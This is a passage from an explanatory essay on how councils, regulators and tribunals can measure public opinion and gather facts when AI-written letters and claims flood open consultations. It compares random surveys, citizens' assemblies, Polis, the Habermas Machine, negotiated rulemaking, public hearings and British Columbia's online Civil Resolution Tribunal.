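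The sample's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000), or about three percentage points. The same formula would give the 20,000 letters a margin of about half a point, but it works only for people picked at random. The estimate from the letters is off by 40 points, and doubling the number from each side would not change that.

Making letters easier to write could in principle make them more representative. If AI led half the opponents and 40% of the supporters to write, about 45% of the letters would oppose the road. But the council would then have 220,000 letters, and it couldn't easily tell how many came from invented neighbours.

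Real surveys are less accurate than the table suggests, because many people don't answer. If the council invites 10,000 people and gets replies from 12% of the opponents and 9% of the supporters, 47% of its respondents will oppose the road. That seven-point error is still far smaller than the error in the letters. A survey that anyone can fill in online loses this advantage, because its respondents are self-selected, as the letter writers are. A city-wide sample also gives the same weight to someone who will live beside the road as to someone who will never see it, so the council might want to sample the nearby streets separately.

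Quartermain recommends short surveys of this kind in English planning, with the areas and groups chosen deliberately. He thinks they would give councils a record of local opinion that a large batch of AI-written letters can't distort. He proposes them as a supplement, because councils must still consider every letter.

### Citizens' assemblies

A survey records what people think before they have heard much about the question. In a citizens' assembly, organisers select a group that resembles the population, and its members hear from experts, discuss the question and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar but surveys the members before and after they deliberate. Interest groups may submit evidence to either, but submitting more text doesn't get them more votes.

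Assemblies have sometimes influenced major decisions. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country end its near-total ban on abortion, and about two-thirds of voters supported the change in a referendum the next year. France's climate convention had less success. President Macron had promised to pass on its 150 members' proposals unfiltered, but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government weakened many others. At their last session, the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

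The French convention cost more than €5 million, or over €33,000 per member. A country can afford that for its climate policy, but a council can't spend anything like it on forty new homes. Meeting online is cheaper. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Stanford platform that hosted dozens of deliberations between 2018 and 2025.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) summarises research in which assemblies led to better decisions in some cases and worse ones in others, and brought opinions together or pushed them apart. Assemblies are also too small to measure opinion precisely, since even a perfectly random group of 150 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Most people decline the invitation, and organisers can balance the group by age and income, but not so easily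 by spare time or interest in politics.

### Finding points of agreement

A council that already knows residents are split can use Polis, an open-source consultation website, to find out what both sides could accept. Far more people can take part than in an assembly. The organiser posts a question with some short statements, and participants click "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone else's. The software groups people who voted alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which unite them.

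Taiwan's Sunflower Movement, a 2014 protest against a trade deal with China, helped make Polis known. vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers and officials set up afterwards, used Polis to help work out how to regulate Uber. vTaiwan also used several other methods, so it is hard to say how much Polis contributed to the rules that followed.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed voting records from 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant was about 33. At those medians, each statement would get roughly 84 votes. If AI helped participants submit ten times as many statements and they cast the same number of votes, each statement would get about eight, too few to show where people agree. The 140-character limit keeps submissions short but would not prevent this increase in their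 number.

An organiser can prevent such a flood by screening each statement before other participants see it. Organisers did this in about half of the conversations where Gelauff could determine the moderation policy. Participants never learn whether the organiser approved their statement. Organisers also wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened, which gave them a good deal of influence over what people discussed.

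The software also influences the result. Polis is meant to use a formula that shows statements with more agreement more often. If two statements separate the groups equally well and have ten votes each, the formula makes one that everyone agreed with 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone disagreed with. For over a year, until July 2026, a bug made Polis choose statements at random instead. Gelauff also recalculated the groups from the final votes and got the same number of groups as Polis in only 70 of 112 conversations. His version isn't necessarily more accurate, but a minister shouldn't attach much importance to a finding that the public has "three groups".

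Polis users are mostly self-selected, as letter-writers are. An organiser can avoid this by inviting a representative sample, as the AI company Anthropic did when it asked roughly 1,000 American adults what principles a language model should follow.

#### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that drafts a statement for a group to agree on. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes up to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose the best. The members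 vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner in writing, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

Participants in 75 groups preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the prospect of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

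The process also brought people's opinions closer together. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Opinions did not converge in this way when people only read what others thought. The first drafts gave minority opinions about as much weight as their share of the group (29%), and the revised drafts gave them more (36%). Still, people's views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

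The researchers then ran a virtual assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert evidence and the system doesn't check facts, so the results can't show that people became better informed. If a group shares a false belief, the system could produce a well-written statement of it.

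*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, even under Habermas's own theory. The researchers reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. A planning committee could use such an account, but it would still have to decide whether to build the houses.

The members also never talk to each other. That spares them some social pressure, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it may also deprive them of the trust and empathy that people can build face to face. Public scepticism may be another obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it.

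It is unclear whether the method works for large groups, because the 2024 experiments tested groups of at most five. The 2026 paper warns that a system seeking the approval of thousands might produce short, bland statements. It suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time. The people at each table could check their table's summary against the original opinions, which nobody could realistically do for a summary of all 1,000. But a point that one person raises would have to survive three rounds of merging, so this design is much better at finding shared opinions than unusual facts.

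*Habermolt* (2026) points out another limit of AI mediation. It saves the mediator's time but not that of participants, who still have to read, write and come back. The paper explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save participants' time, but the authority would then be hearing from software that predicts what residents think, and it could have run that software without asking them.

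### Getting facts out of the parties

A regulator that needs facts wants people to send their best evidence and leave out the rest. Wagner argues that US rulemaking encourages the opposite, because it lacks the filters that other parts of the law rely on. Appeals courts limit the length of briefs and even the font size, and trial judges can exclude repetitive evidence. People who comment on a regulation face no such limits, and if they leave something out, they could lose the chance to raise it in court.

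She quotes a trade association whose comments to EPA filled about a foot and a half of shelf. When it challenged the rules in court, it had to fit its case into 100 pages, so it dropped many points. It later conceded that on some of them "we were just whining". The association apparently knew which arguments were weak but had no reason to leave them out until a court limited its space.

Wagner would limit the length of comments and could require people to verify their data. She would also have courts defer more to an agency when groups on all sides had participated vigorously. That would give the agency a reason to keep the record short enough for poorer groups to follow.

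An agency can also ask more specific questions. A labour department planning a rule about heat in warehouses could ask for the temperature, the date, where the thermometer was and how many people were working nearby, instead of inviting views on the rule. A chatbot can answer these questions too, but staff can compare the answers with weather records. However, people can only answer the questions the department thought to ask. A final open question would help, though staff would have to read the answers.

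Another option is to let commenters respond to each other. The Federal Communications Commission normally follows its comment period with a second period for replies. If a satellite company claims that a rule would cost $50 million, its competitors can point out any costs it counted twice. An extra round takes several more weeks, though, and some rules attract comments from only one side. For those rules, Wagner suggests that the agency appoint an advocate for the missing side.

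#### Negotiated rulemaking

In negotiated rulemaking, which Congress formally authorised in 1990, an agency brings the main interested parties together to draft a proposed rule. The committee normally has at most 25 members, who try to reach a consensus. Overwhelming the other members with documents is a poor tactic, because a member who wants a concession has to persuade people who can refuse it.

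The record is disappointing. Cary Coglianese found in a 1997 article that the early negotiations had neither saved much time nor reduced lawsuits, though supporters disputed his counts. The agency must still publish the committee's draft for public comment, so negotiation adds a stage to the process. It could reduce comments if the main groups were satisfied, but a group without a seat on the committee has as much reason to object as before.

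Wagner proposes nearly the reverse. A small team of agency experts would write a first draft without any contact with interest groups, lawyers or political appointees. Outside specialists would then review it, and if the official proposal departed from the draft in any major way, the agency would have to explain why. The draft would give everybody a short, readable starting point. But a team that works alone may design a rule around a machine that no warehouse uses, and would learn of the mistake only when the comments arrived.

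### Giving people a hearing

People who want a hearing may care more about whether the decision-makers listened than about how well a council records their points. Murray thinks councils should rely less on letters and reports and more on face-to-face engagement. She compares them to universities that have stopped trying to detect AI in essays and now look for other evidence that students have learned. She also thinks councils should ask for evidence of public support instead of waiting for objections.

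A public meeting limits how much people can say, because only one person can speak at a time. Speakers also have to turn up, which shows that they exist and care enough to come. They may read from an AI-written script, but a councillor can interrupt with a question. If the councillor asks where the traffic at a junction starts, a resident who queues there every morning can answer, but someone repeating a chatbot's point about congestion probably can't.

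The same limit on volume leaves people out. More than 200 people spoke at the Southern California hearing on gas appliances. At three minutes each, 200 speakers take ten hours, and hearing one speaker for each of the 20,000 emails would have taken about 1,000 hours. Meetings also favour people who live nearby, have the evening free and don't mind speaking in public. Letting people join by video helps those who can't travel, but makes it easier for a campaign to fill the list of speakers. If too many people sign up, a council could assign the slots by lot instead of in order of registration, which would at least stop a well-organised group from taking them all.

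### Somewhere else for simple cases to go

Courts can't replace a lawsuit with a survey, because each party has a right to a decision on her own case. But legislatures can send simple disputes to a cheaper and less formal body. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal, handles claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes, and some claims about car accidents and intimate images.

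The process starts with a free online tool that asks simple questions and gives legal information based on the answers. In the year to March 2025, people used it 35,146 times, and a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal thinks many of the people who didn't make a claim solved the problem themselves, though some may have given up. In most types of case, the two sides then try to negotiate online, and a case manager helps if they can't agree. A tribunal member decides any issues they haven't settled, usually from written evidence.

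Most disputes never reach that last stage. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, the parties settled or withdrew 54% of the disputes that closed that year, and tribunal members issued final decisions in 23%. Disputes cost an average of C$2,109 each. Only 4% of the participants invited to take a survey replied, and 80% of those who did felt that the tribunal had treated them fairly.

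But the tribunal has also become much slower.

| Year to March | New claims | Closed | Still open at year end | Average days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,260 | 4,755 | 4,447 | 150 |
| 2024 | 7,815 | 6,126 | 6,166 | 208 |
| 2025 | 8,806 | 6,928 | 8,044 | 277 |

At the 2025 rate, clearing the open cases would take about 14 months even if no new ones arrived. The tribunal blames rising claims and too little money for staff, and does not mention AI. That explanation seems right for the latest year, when small claims rose by 4% and motor injury claims by 61%. In June 2026 the tribunal was still trying to work faster, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026).

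It is hard to say whether an ordinary court would have been faster. Small claims that went to trial in England and Wales in early 2026 had waited a median of 37.6 weeks (263 days), according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026). The British Columbian median for small claims was 198 days, but that figure includes cases that settled early.

Other tribunals do report trouble with AI. Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped increase its workload by 70% in three years, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. The country's financial complaints body now asks people to keep complaints simple, because staff have to search long AI-written ones for the actual issue. An informal tribunal is probably more exposed to this than a court, because it has removed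 most other obstacles to filing. Its main protection is that it can ask the questions itself. A case manager may learn in a ten-minute phone call what would take hours to find in a long written complaint.

Simple procedures can also leave important facts unresolved. In 2024 a British Columbia court overturned a tribunal decision that had ordered a condominium owner to undo alterations. The dispute depended on whether the building's council had approved the alterations, and the court found that the tribunal hadn't adequately considered whether it needed a fuller procedure to find out. When people represent themselves, an oral hearing may be necessary even if neither side asks for one.

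US federal courts have a more limited option, which is to use magistrate judges. A court's own judges appoint them, and they can decide a whole civil case if both sides consent. Courts can add magistrate judges without Congress creating new judgeships, though Congress still has to fund them. Many of the fastest-growing types of self-represented case are against the government and can involve constitutional rights, so they are less suitable for a small-claims process than a dispute over a C$3,000 ceiling repair.

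### Who decides what people may talk about?

All these designs give officials or organisers more control than an open call for comments does. Officials choose the survey questions, the assembly's experts and the members of a negotiating committee. Anybody can say that the question is wrong in an open submission, but a council that wants a road could ask residents which of three routes they prefer without asking whether they want it at all.

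Rules can limit this control. Opponents of the road could choose half of the assembly's experts and approve the wording of the survey. An independent body could draw the sample, and a Polis organiser could publish every rejected statement with the reason for rejecting it. Gelauff recommends that organisers reanalyse the data after voting ends, and opponents could do the same if the organiser publishes the data. These safeguards work only if officials accept them, and the officials whose control most needs limiting may be the least willing to do so.

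Sampling is a poor way to find rare knowledge, whatever safeguards are added. Suppose one resident in 5,000 knows that an old culvert runs under the site. A random sample of 1,000 residents has only an 18% chance of including one of them, and a survey probably wouldn't ask about culverts anyway. In a city of 500,000 adults, about 100 would know about the culvert. In an open consultation, officials would learn about it if just one of those people wrote in and an official read the letter.

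That is a strong reason to keep the open channel, and the law generally requires it anyway in English planning and US rulemaking. The alternatives therefore won't save officials much reading unless people send fewer letters. People might send fewer if the council announced at the start that it would measure support with a random survey and use the letters only for new facts and arguments. A campaign would then have less reason to send 20,000 versions of the same objection, if councillors kept to the announcement when the letters arrived.
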